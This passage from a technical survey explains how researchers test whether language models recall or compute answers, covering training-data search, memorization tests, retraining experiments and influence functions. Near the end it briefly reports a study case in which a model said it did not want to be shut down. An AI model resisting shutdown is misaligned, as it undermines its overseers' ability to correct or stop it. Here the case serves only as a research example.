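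The experiment shows that a remembered answer can override written reasoning, but these percentages don't measure how much models normally rely on memory. The researchers trained each wrong answer into the model over eight passes, which is probably stronger exposure than most questions get in ordinary training. The misleading sentence also tests whether a model defers to an expert, and a model that had reasoned carefully might still change its answer.

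Models adopted planted answers less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, which is consistent with models working out more of their answers in those two fields. Planting answers still had some effect there, so even a correct written solution to a widely published problem can come from memory.

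## Searching the training text and testing for memorization

Researchers can find out whether a solution or a line of verse was in a model's training data by searching that data, but most developers keep it private. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues had to search a proxy corpus instead. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are an exception because anyone can search the text they trained on. A search shows only which text the model had available, so researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether it memorized that text.

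### How to search trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of an OLMo model's response that occur word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data comprises 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including its fine-tuning examples. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens.

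Reading the whole corpus for each response would take far too long, so the tool uses an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes this index, a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the dictionary order of the text that starts there. For the tiny corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
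6. the mat

To look up "the mat was wet", we find where it would go in the list, just after entry 6. Texts that begin alike sit next to each other, so the longest match, here "the mat", must be with a neighboring entry. A computer can find the right place among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for this corpus.

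OLMoTrace uses the index in five steps:

1. Find the longest match that starts at each token of the response, and drop any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past a period or a line break.
2. Multiply together how common each token in a match is, and keep the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. These are mostly long matches with unusual words.
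3. Retrieve up to 10 documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words fit the prompt and the response.

These rules suit long answers better than the examples that circuit researchers use. The tool can't match both lines of a couplet because matches stop at line breaks, and the second step discards an answer like "Austin" because it is too common. In such cases, an investigator can query the index directly for the whole couplet or for documents that contain both "Dallas" and "Austin".

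Only someone with a model's full training data can search it this way, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku means Anthropic. Outsiders can search public text as a proxy. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) provides a web page that finds exact matches in two public training sets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and in a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A match makes it more likely that a closed model was trained on the text, but the lack of a match is inconclusive, as it was for SOCRATES.

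### Why a match does not prove recall

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the matching documents did not necessarily cause the output. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a competition math problem. Its solution included the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of working appears in its fine-tuning data. The model may have recalled the line. But if it had calculated the number and used the usual notation, it would have written the same line, and the search would have found the same match.

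Stock phrases raise the same problem. Even if a search found "verdant green" in a million documents, we wouldn't know how a model came to end a line with it.

The position of a match can also mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. But a decision takes only a few words, so it could never contain many of the matched tokens, and OLMoTrace discards short, common matches. The low share for decisions therefore doesn't show that the model recalls its arguments but computes its decisions.

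### Why a missing match does not disprove it

Small changes to a text can make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. On snippets of 7 tokens it still did better than a competing method, because snippets that short rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens it did much worse. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

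An exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models can learn a fact without memorizing its wording, so a shortcut from Dallas to Austin could come from thousands of pages that each state the connection differently.

A model can even reproduce a long passage that an exact search of its training text would not find. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of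 them.

A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, reduced this to about 1%. Most of the remaining sequences followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched for text similar to a few of them, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one. They saw no sign that their models had invented a matching passage. But these models were small, and a stronger one could presumably work out more text without having seen it.

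In a second experiment, they fine-tuned existing models on corrupted copies of recent texts. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different tokens each time. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters then reproduced the original exactly, although none of the copies contained it intact.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) confirmed the basic finding with a retrained OLMo-2-1B. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, though none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. The figure depends on which sequences researchers choose, so it isn't comparable with the 40%.

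These results seem to undermine the common argument that a model must have trained on a long passage if it can recite it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that training on a near-duplicate of a passage amounts, for practical purposes, to training on the passage. On their view, a model that completes a famous quotation after seeing slightly different copies of it has memorized the quotation, so the case is not a counterexample.

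The two groups, which share an author, agree on most of the facts. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also conclude that exact overlap is a poor definition of what was in the training data. The reply seems right for someone studying a circuit. If the training data contained a couplet one word different from Haiku's, recall could explain Haiku's line just as well as if the couplets were identical. An investigator who finds no exact match should therefore look for near matches before treating a text as new.

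### Comparing a passage with text the model has not seen

Researchers call it extraction when they prompt a model and it reproduces a memorized training passage. To show that the passage was memorized, they must rule out that it was simply easy to predict. Ghosh and colleagues, whose definition of memorization compares the model with one trained on everything else, turn that comparison into a score:

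(lowest loss without the passage − loss with it) ÷ lowest loss without the passage

If a model's loss on a passage is 2.0 at best when trained without it and 0.5 when trained with it, the score is 0.75. Training a new model for every passage takes a huge amount of compute. In experiments with artificial languages, using the loss on a different, unseen string that was about as common in the language gave similar results.

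Cooper and colleagues develop a similar idea for ordinary text, which they call a matched comparison. It starts from the generation probability, which is the probability that the model, given the beginning of a passage, will write the rest exactly:

generation probability = P(first token) × P(second token) × … × P(last token)

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and all the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token ending has a generation probability of 0.35, and a 50-token ending has a generation probability of 0.005. A single pass over the known text gives all the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate the passage.

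The investigator then needs controls, which are passages the model can't have trained on but that otherwise resemble the suspected passage. They should come from the same kind of source and have the same length and format. If the suspected passage is from a Wikipedia article, the controls could be excerpts from articles written after the model's training data ends. The investigator prompts the model with the controls and scores the results the same way as for the suspected passage.

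Without controls, copying from the prompt can look like memorization. In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues put a passage in the prompt and asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat it word for word. The model succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen.

### From the comparison to a p-value

With N controls, the result of the comparison is a p-value:

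p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose there are 99 controls, and 2 of them score at least as high as the suspected passage. Then

p = (1 + 2) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03

If the suspected passage were unseen by the model, like the other 99, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and would finish in the top three only 3% of the time. An investigator can therefore conclude that the model memorized the passage if the accepted false-positive rate is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

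The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With 99 controls, p can't fall below 0.01, even if the passage beats them all. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 controls.

A p-value of 0.03 means that unseen passages would do at least this well 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance the model didn't memorize the passage. The false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 100 unseen passages at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms.

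The test depends on good controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected passage for reasons unrelated to memorization, the test will be too lenient and can count the passage as memorized when it wasn't. If some controls were in the training data, the test will usually be too strict, because memorized controls raise the score that the passage has to beat.

### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

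Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ends. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens of the passage exactly, always choosing its most likely token.

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of hits |
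|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

We calculate the floor with the same formula. The model reproduced 91 of the 10-token controls, so the floor is (1 + 91) ÷ 5,001, or 1.84%. We would therefore expect about a quarter of the apparent recitations just because some text is easy to predict, but we can't tell which ones from this comparison. For 50-token endings, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the true share is probably below 5%.

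Counting exact reproductions doesn't show how close the model came in the other cases, so the researchers also compared generation probabilities, this time letting the model sample from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they counted a 10-token ending as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95, or about 99.5% per token. For 50-token endings, the threshold was only 0.0000089, or about 79% per token. After they subtracted the expected false positives, 1.06% of the 10-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings counted as memorized. Longer endings are harder to reproduce, but they provide better evidence of memorization because the model almost never gives unseen ones even this small a probability.

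Twelve of the 5,000 controls were dated after the cutoff but contained text from before it, which the model may have seen in training. When the researchers removed these twelve, the share of 50-token endings that counted as memorized rose from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level they could test.

### Thresholds for whole books

For books, Cooper and colleagues compared a title known to be in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. They first removed the newer book's quotations of older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored overlapping 50-token stretches throughout both books and set the threshold just above the newer book's highest score. Overlapping stretches of one book aren't a random sample,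 so this method doesn't give a false-positive rate for the thresholds.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token, which is high for a novel the model has never seen. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. The thresholds are far lower than the one for Wikipedia, so an investigator can't use a threshold from one kind of text for another.

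A model may never output most of what it has memorized, so asking it to continue a text and getting something else is a poor way to rule out memorization. Having a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples. Llama would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, which Cooper and colleagues treat as a realistic limit.

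### Testing a line of verse or a one-word answer

Extraction studies usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Haiku's line about the starving rabbit has seven words, or nine or ten tokens at the same rate. Its length is close to that of the shorter Wikipedia endings, for which about a quarter of the hits were no better than chance predictions. A line this short can still pass the test, but only if the model gives every token a probability close to 1.

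Sayings are just as difficult. An earlier method treated a quotation as memorized if researchers could find a prompt shorter than the quotation that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly looser version of this test to Llama 2 13B and found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ends.

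Another problem is that Haiku wrote the line being tested. A model tends to give high probability to its own word choices, so the line would probably score higher than couplets by human poets even if it were entirely new. The controls have to be selected in the same way as the suspected passage, so a fairer set would be second lines that Haiku writes after newly composed first lines. If Haiku gives those lines equally high probability, the high probability of the rabbit line is no reason to suspect recall.

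The test has almost no power for one-word answers. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B predicted the next token correctly for 65% of the training passages, but also for 58% of the unseen ones. A probability can't exceed 1, so if many controls already have probabilities close to 1, a memorized answer's probability can't be much higher than theirs.

For the question about Dallas, good controls would be similar questions about other cities, none of them answered in the training data. A model that composes its answers will assign high probabilities to many of the control answers too. If, to use invented numbers, it gives "Austin" a probability of 0.95 and 20 of 99 controls score at least as high, then p is 0.21. That is no evidence of memorization, but the model could produce the same result whether it looked up the answer directly or went through Texas. Even if "Austin" scored higher than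 every control, the reason might be only that the model had learned more about Dallas than about the other cities.

The test also checks whether the model memorized one particular passage, but the model may have learned a shortcut from many passages. Finding that it never memorized a sentence about Dallas and Austin would therefore not make the shortcut less likely.

### When a passage fails the test

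Cooper and colleagues stress that when a passage doesn't pass the threshold, this is not evidence against memorization. The method limits how often investigators wrongly conclude that a model memorized something, but not how often they miss real cases. The model may have stored the passage in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out, the passage may be so predictable that unseen text scores just as well, or some of the controls may have been in the training data.

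A passage can fail the test even if the model was trained on it. Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, yet only one of its 50-token stretches scored above the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B. The model may have retained a good deal of the plot, or even some of the wording, without predicting the text any better than it predicts the newer Finder novel used for comparison. Likewise, if Haiku's line about the rabbit failed the test, that would not strengthen the case for planning, which would still rest on the interventions.

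## Removing training data and training again

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a particular text is counterfactual retraining, which means training again on altered data to see whether a behavior still appears. Neither a corpus search nor a memorization test shows this dependence. If a model trained without any text that links Dallas to Austin still answers "Austin", its answer doesn't depend on such text.

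### How to run the experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide which text to remove, for example every document that names both Dallas and Austin.
2. Remove it, and if possible fill the gap with unrelated text so that the amount of training stays the same.
3. Train one model on the edited data and one on the original data. Train a third on data that has lost a similar amount of random text, but none of the text under study.
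4. Compare all three on the target questions, and on other questions that the removal should not affect.

The third model is a control, because any large deletion might make a model worse. The effect of the targeted text is

effect = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after targeted removal

Suppose a model scores 85% when trained on all the data, 80% when retrained without a random portion of it, and 50% when retrained without the targeted text. The effect of the targeted text is then 30 points, the difference between the two retrained models, rather than 35.

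### Facts that OLMo learns early

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started from an early saved copy of each model rather than from scratch, and repeated a short stretch of its training (500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger) on edited data. The test questions asked the model to choose simple facts, such as the capital of France, from a list of candidates. For each stretch, the researchers picked facts that the original model first got right at the end of that stretch and still got right much later.

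The narrower of two removals replaced every document that named both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", which affected between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. The broader one replaced every document that named either of them, which affected between 17.3% and 43.7%.

Removing the co-occurrences weakened learning, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that type of fact. Removing all mentions prevented learning completely. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model does not explain the effect. When the researchers instead moved documents with both names from a later stretch of training into an earlier one, the model got more of the later facts right ahead of time.

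So co-occurrence helps a model learn a fact, but the models had other sources. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several, including the unchanged documents from before the repeated stretch and chains of documents that connect the two names through a third. Of these, only the chains would require anything like composition.

The broad removal gives a clearer result, but it can't distinguish recall from composition. Deleting every document that names Dallas or Austin also deletes the evidence that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, so a model that composes these facts would fail just as badly as one that recalls the answer.

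The result also depends on how researchers find relevant text. For questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on the selected questions from 84.8% to 46.8% when they matched documents by keywords, but only to 57.1% when they used a neural network's measure of similarity. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents from all their tests and rated only 9.8% to 61.3% of them, depending on the test and matching method, as containing enough information to answer the question. This kind of filter therefore removes a lot of irrelevant text and can still miss relevant text.

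### Removing facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included the random-removal control. They removed text about 500 facts from a Persian corpus in various ways, then took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested it in Persian with questions about these facts, each offering the right answer and four similar wrong ones, such as other cities in the same region.

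| Persian text removed | Share of Persian tokens | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No training on Persian at all | – | 26.0% |

Training on the full Persian corpus raised the English model's score by 20.6 points. Removing the co-occurrences reduced that gain by 6.6 points, about a third, and removing all sentences about the subjects reduced it by 14.2. Removing text at random changed the score by only three questions out of 500, so losing 8% of the text does not by itself explain the lower scores.

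Many facts remained answerable after the researchers removed every sentence that stated them with both names. The filter covered short forms such as "Picasso" for "Pablo Picasso", and five ways of writing "physics" in Persian. But it checked each sentence separately, so it could miss facts spread across two sentences. For example, in "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton", neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton".

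Oji and colleagues support this explanation by looking at the facts the model got wrong in English, which it could hardly have carried over from its English training. After co-occurrence removal, the model still answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian, almost as many as with nothing removed (32.1%). With all sentences about the subject removed, it answered 24.4% correctly, about the same as the model that had not trained on Persian.

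Guessing accounts for some of the other correct answers. When the researchers drew the wrong options at random from the answers to similar questions, accuracy after subject removal rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. An Iranian name suggests an Iranian city, and random options seldom include more than one. Among facts about Persian subjects that it knew in English, even the model without Persian training chose the right Persian answer 44.2% of the time with random options, but only 29.2% with close ones.

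Some knowledge also transferred from English. With all Persian sentences about the subjects removed, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the facts it also answered correctly in English, compared with 24.4% of the facts it got wrong in English. Similarly, a filter that removes English text about Dallas and Austin could leave the fact available in Spanish text.

### What a surviving answer leaves open

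Suppose researchers remove every document that names both Dallas and Austin and train again, and the new model still answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model may have inferred the answer by first identifying the state as Texas. It may also have guessed, since Austin is a frequent answer to questions about capitals, or learned the pairing from text that the filter missed. The result shows that the model didn't need the removed documents, but it doesn't prove that the model inferred the answer.

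Researchers can make a correct guess less likely by choosing rare answers and close alternatives. Text that the first removal missed is harder to deal with. Removing the text that places Dallas in Texas as well could show whether the answer depends on that step. But any missed text about Dallas and Austin probably mentions Texas too, so the second removal may delete it at the same time.

Even with a perfect filter, the retrained model is a different model. The original may have answered through a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Without the text that created this link, the new model might learn to go through Texas instead. Its correct answer would show that composition can replace the shortcut, but not that the original model composed.

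### Withholding the combination but keeping the facts

Experiments with invented facts avoid most of the filtering problems. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) uses 32 people and 32 relations, all invented, such as "trainer" and "assessor", which gives 1,024 facts. Each fact appears in the training data as its own sentence. The data also includes multi-step questions, such as "Who is the trainer of this person's assessor?", with worked answers, but the researchers leave some person–relation pairs out of these examples.

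For example, the training data might include the fact that Jesse's trainer is Delaney but no worked answer that uses it. Each test question requires at least one barred pair, so the model has to use a fact in a way that the training data never uses it.

This design is cleaner than deleting text from a real corpus because it separates knowing a fact from having seen it combined with others. All the single facts stay in the data, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from missing knowledge. The researchers also generated all the text, so they know that no worked answer uses a barred pair and don't have to search for other spellings or stray sentences. Guessing would rarely succeed, since a random choice among 32 people is right about 3% of the time.

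The researchers trained 12-million-parameter models on different mixes of single facts and worked answers. On questions with barred pairs, some mixture of the two always beat training on either alone, and barring more pairs lowered the best score. This suggests that the models learned from the worked answers a general way of chaining facts, and could apply it to facts they had only seen alone.

However, these models wrote out each step before answering, so the experiment tests written composition. Composing the steps inside a single forward pass is a harder case. Johnston and colleagues found signs that a model needs only one copy of each fact, not two, when it writes out the steps.

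Zhang and Chen applied the same idea to immediate answers. They invented two worlds of 500 entities each, trained models on single facts from both, and included two-step sentences from only the first. An ordinary transformer almost never correctly answered two-step questions about the second world, so they built one that runs the same four layers twice. Between the two runs, it feeds the bridge entity back in the form it would have as an input word. When they trained this model to predict only the answers, it got nearly all the questions right.

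When they trained it to predict every word, as language models normally do, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49% by the end of training. The single facts had been in the data throughout. Whether a model composes can depend on its design, what it is trained to predict and when the researchers stop training, as well as on the data. If a retrained model fails, the removal of the text is only one possible reason.

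### Cost and the available substitutes

Measuring the effect of a single passage exactly takes two full training runs, one with the passage and one without it. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which inserts a 194-token passage into one batch early in training. The design requires 32 runs, with eight random seeds in each of four conditions. Doing this for every document that might matter to a large commercial model would be too expensive. Researchers more often estimate a document's influence without retraining, and sometimes check the estimates with small retraining runs. *DATE-LM* (2025), for example, removes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrains.

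Retraining is practical with small models. Huang and colleagues trained each of theirs for only 300 steps, or about 10 million tokens. But a small model may rely on memorized answers, as some of Johnston and colleagues' models did, where a larger model would compose the answer. Removing the same training data may therefore eliminate an answer from a small model but not from a large one.

Another way to save money is to start from an existing model, but whatever that model has already learned stays in it. This suited the Persian study, because the starting model had been trained on English and the researchers wanted to know what it would carry over. They mixed English text into the later training to limit forgetting. Starting from an existing model would not work for Haiku and Dallas, because training Haiku further on text that never mentions Dallas and Austin together would not remove a link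 it already had.

Going back to an early copy, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But their experiments cover only the first few thousand steps of training, so they provide little evidence about how the finished OLMo models answer the same questions.

### Differences that come from chance

Two runs on the same data can also produce different models. Nadkarni and colleagues found that results varied even when they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same documents in the same order. They attribute this to the way training is spread over many processors, and they ran each capital-city experiment five times. In Zhang and Chen's six runs of the special model on every-word prediction, final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%.

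Whether a model recalls or computes can depend on chance. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to three digits. Under one training method, the model eventually learned to solve new sums with one random seed but never did with the other. If the researchers had removed some training data before the run that failed, they could easily have blamed the removal.

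An investigator needs several runs with the text and several without it. Oji and colleagues trained only one model per condition. The 14.2-point drop they found after subject removal is probably too large to be noise, especially since random removal had almost no effect. The 6.6-point drop for co-occurrences is less certain.

### Filters that change the corpus too much

The more thorough a removal is, the more it changes what else the model learns. Names such as Iran, China and Microsoft were so frequent in the Persian corpus that subject removal for five of them would have deleted about 6% of all tokens, so Oji and colleagues replaced those facts with rarer ones. Circuit studies tend to use famous facts, and removing every document that mentions Texas would also remove a lot of American history, politics and sport.

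The text that replaces the removed data can also affect the result. In one version of the Persian experiment, the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral sentence that kept the name. Accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when they deleted the sentences instead. When they phrased the test items as questions rather than statements, replacement gave accuracy 2.9 points higher than deletion.

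Editing a few words changes the corpus less than deleting documents. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, which reduced the models' tendency to match professions with stereotyped genders. Edits like this work when the suspected cause is a particular word, but a fact that many documents express in different ways is harder to edit out.

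### Looking inside the retrained model

In these removal studies, Nadkarni, Oji, Huang and their colleagues all compared models' answers. This can show whether a model still gives an answer after retraining, but not whether it reaches the answer in the same way. None of the studies traced a circuit in the original model and then again after retraining.

Fu and colleagues came closer with an experiment on numbers. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, altering the numbers in the text in several ways, and then examined the vectors the models learned for the numbers 0 to 999. They used a simple classifier to predict each number's last digit from its vector, and scored its accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

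| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each training sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each training sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped in from other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The models thus learned about last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path handles only the last digits. A model can learn the information such a path needs from ordinary text, without storing a list of sums. The experiment doesn't show how a model uses this information, because the researchers examined the number vectors and did not trace a circuit for addition.

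Their results also show that comparing models by appearance can be misleading. The number vectors contained a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, which survived every alteration, even the random draws that made the last digit unreadable. This pattern can arise just because some numbers are more common than others. An investigator who looked only for the pattern would have concluded that altering the text made no difference.

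Researchers have studied circuits under different training data in toy models. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found a two-stage circuit in small models trained to write out two-step answers, and a three-stage circuit after adding three-step examples. Zhang and Chen used interventions to learn why their special model got worse. Late in training, it still identified the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions in 17 of 18 runs, and it answered all the single-fact questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so most of the failure was in the second step. The answers alone would have made it look as if the model had stopped composing altogether.

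For the Dallas question, the missing experiment would train several models with the text that pairs Dallas with Austin and several without it, then swap Texas for California in each model. If the swap worked equally well in both groups, but the direct link from Dallas to Austin was weaker in the models trained without that text, then the text would probably be the source of the direct link but not of the route through Texas.

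## Estimating which documents influenced an answer

An influence function uses gradients to estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. This approximates the effect of retraining the model without that document. Researchers have used these estimates to argue that language models solve mathematics problems with general procedures rather than stored solutions.

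### Deriving the influence score

The estimate combines the gradient of the answer's loss, the gradient of the training document's loss, and the Hessian of the average training loss. Each gradient measures how fast the corresponding loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how its gradient changes as the parameters change.

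The derivation, as set out by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, has five steps:

1. Assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over n documents. The documents' gradients then add up to zero, since otherwise some small change would lower the loss further.
2. Give one document a small extra weight, ε. Its gradient no longer cancels out, and the parameters must move to restore the balance.
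3. A small move changes the average gradient by the Hessian times the move. To restore the balance, the move has to be −ε × inverse Hessian × document gradient.
4. This move changes the answer's loss by the answer gradient times the move.
5. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/n.

Together, these steps give

rise in the answer's loss after removal ≈ (1/n) × answer gradient × inverse Hessian × document gradient

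The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score. With this sign convention, a positive score means removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported the answer. Some papers instead measure how giving the document more weight changes the loss, which reverses the sign.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents. The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the parameters don't interact. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian then just means dividing the first number by 10 and the second by 0.5. If the answer's gradient is (1, 1), three documents might score as follows:

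| Document | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| C | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2 |

Removing B would raise the answer's loss by about 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002, which lowers its probability by about 0.2%. Removing C would raise the probability by the same amount. Document A has the largest gradient but only a fifth of B's influence, because the curvature for the first parameter is high. The rest of the training data would keep that parameter close to its current value if A were removed.

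Real language models don't meet the assumptions behind this calculation. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so the inverse may not exist. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to every curvature. Where the curvature is 0.001, the calculation would multiply a gradient by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 10 with damping of 0.1.

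Sindlinger and colleagues note that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of actually removing a document and retraining. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that influence functions agree better with a different quantity, the effect of removing a document while penalizing any departure from the model's original predictions. This may even be an advantage for studying an existing circuit, because a model retrained from scratch could reach the same answer in a different way.

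### What EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate

A single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. No computer can store that many, and practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the full Hessian.

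K-FAC treats the layers as independent of each other. It replaces each layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. These are the averages that Merullo and colleagues used to sort weights by curvature. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that these matrices define, but uses the model's gradients to remeasure the curvature along each one. This corrects part of the error that comes from treating inputs and output gradients as unrelated.

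TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), uses a random projection to compress each gradient to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It replaces the Hessian with a matrix of how the compressed gradients vary together, which gives less weight to directions that many gradients share. It also scales all gradients to the same length, so that a document can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. The paper applied TrackStar to models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, without first using keywords to narrow down the candidate documents.

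Researchers can check such estimates with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and record how well each retrained model predicts the answer. They also predict these results by adding up the influence scores of the documents in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, so a method that ranks all the subsets correctly scores 1.

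Heo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, and EK-FAC did best among the methods that can handle models with billions of parameters. For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, retraining took too much compute, so they judged other methods by how closely their rankings matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, methods that matched EK-FAC's top-ranked documents more closely also tended to predict the results of retraining better (a rank correlation of 0.95). For the larger models, however, the study had no retraining results to check EK-FAC itself against.

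### More abstract influence in larger models

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere became the first to use EK-FAC on large language models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* summarizes the results for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. If a model built its responses by splicing together training text, the training sequences that most influenced a response should contain statements nearly identical to those in the response.

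In one test, a model said it didn't want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they covered related themes, such as survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. For a math word problem, the smallest model's top sequence shared only the word "clip", while the largest model's explained how to solve a similar problem. The researchers also translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish, and the English sequences that had influenced the original affected the translations much more in larger models than in smaller ones.

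A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but the influence of any one sequence was far smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Anthropic concludes that the models did not seem to be reciting individual training examples token by token. This is good evidence against recall from a single document, but much weaker evidence against recall of a passage that appears in the training data thousands of times, because removing one copy would make little difference.

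### Mathematics and facts in Command R

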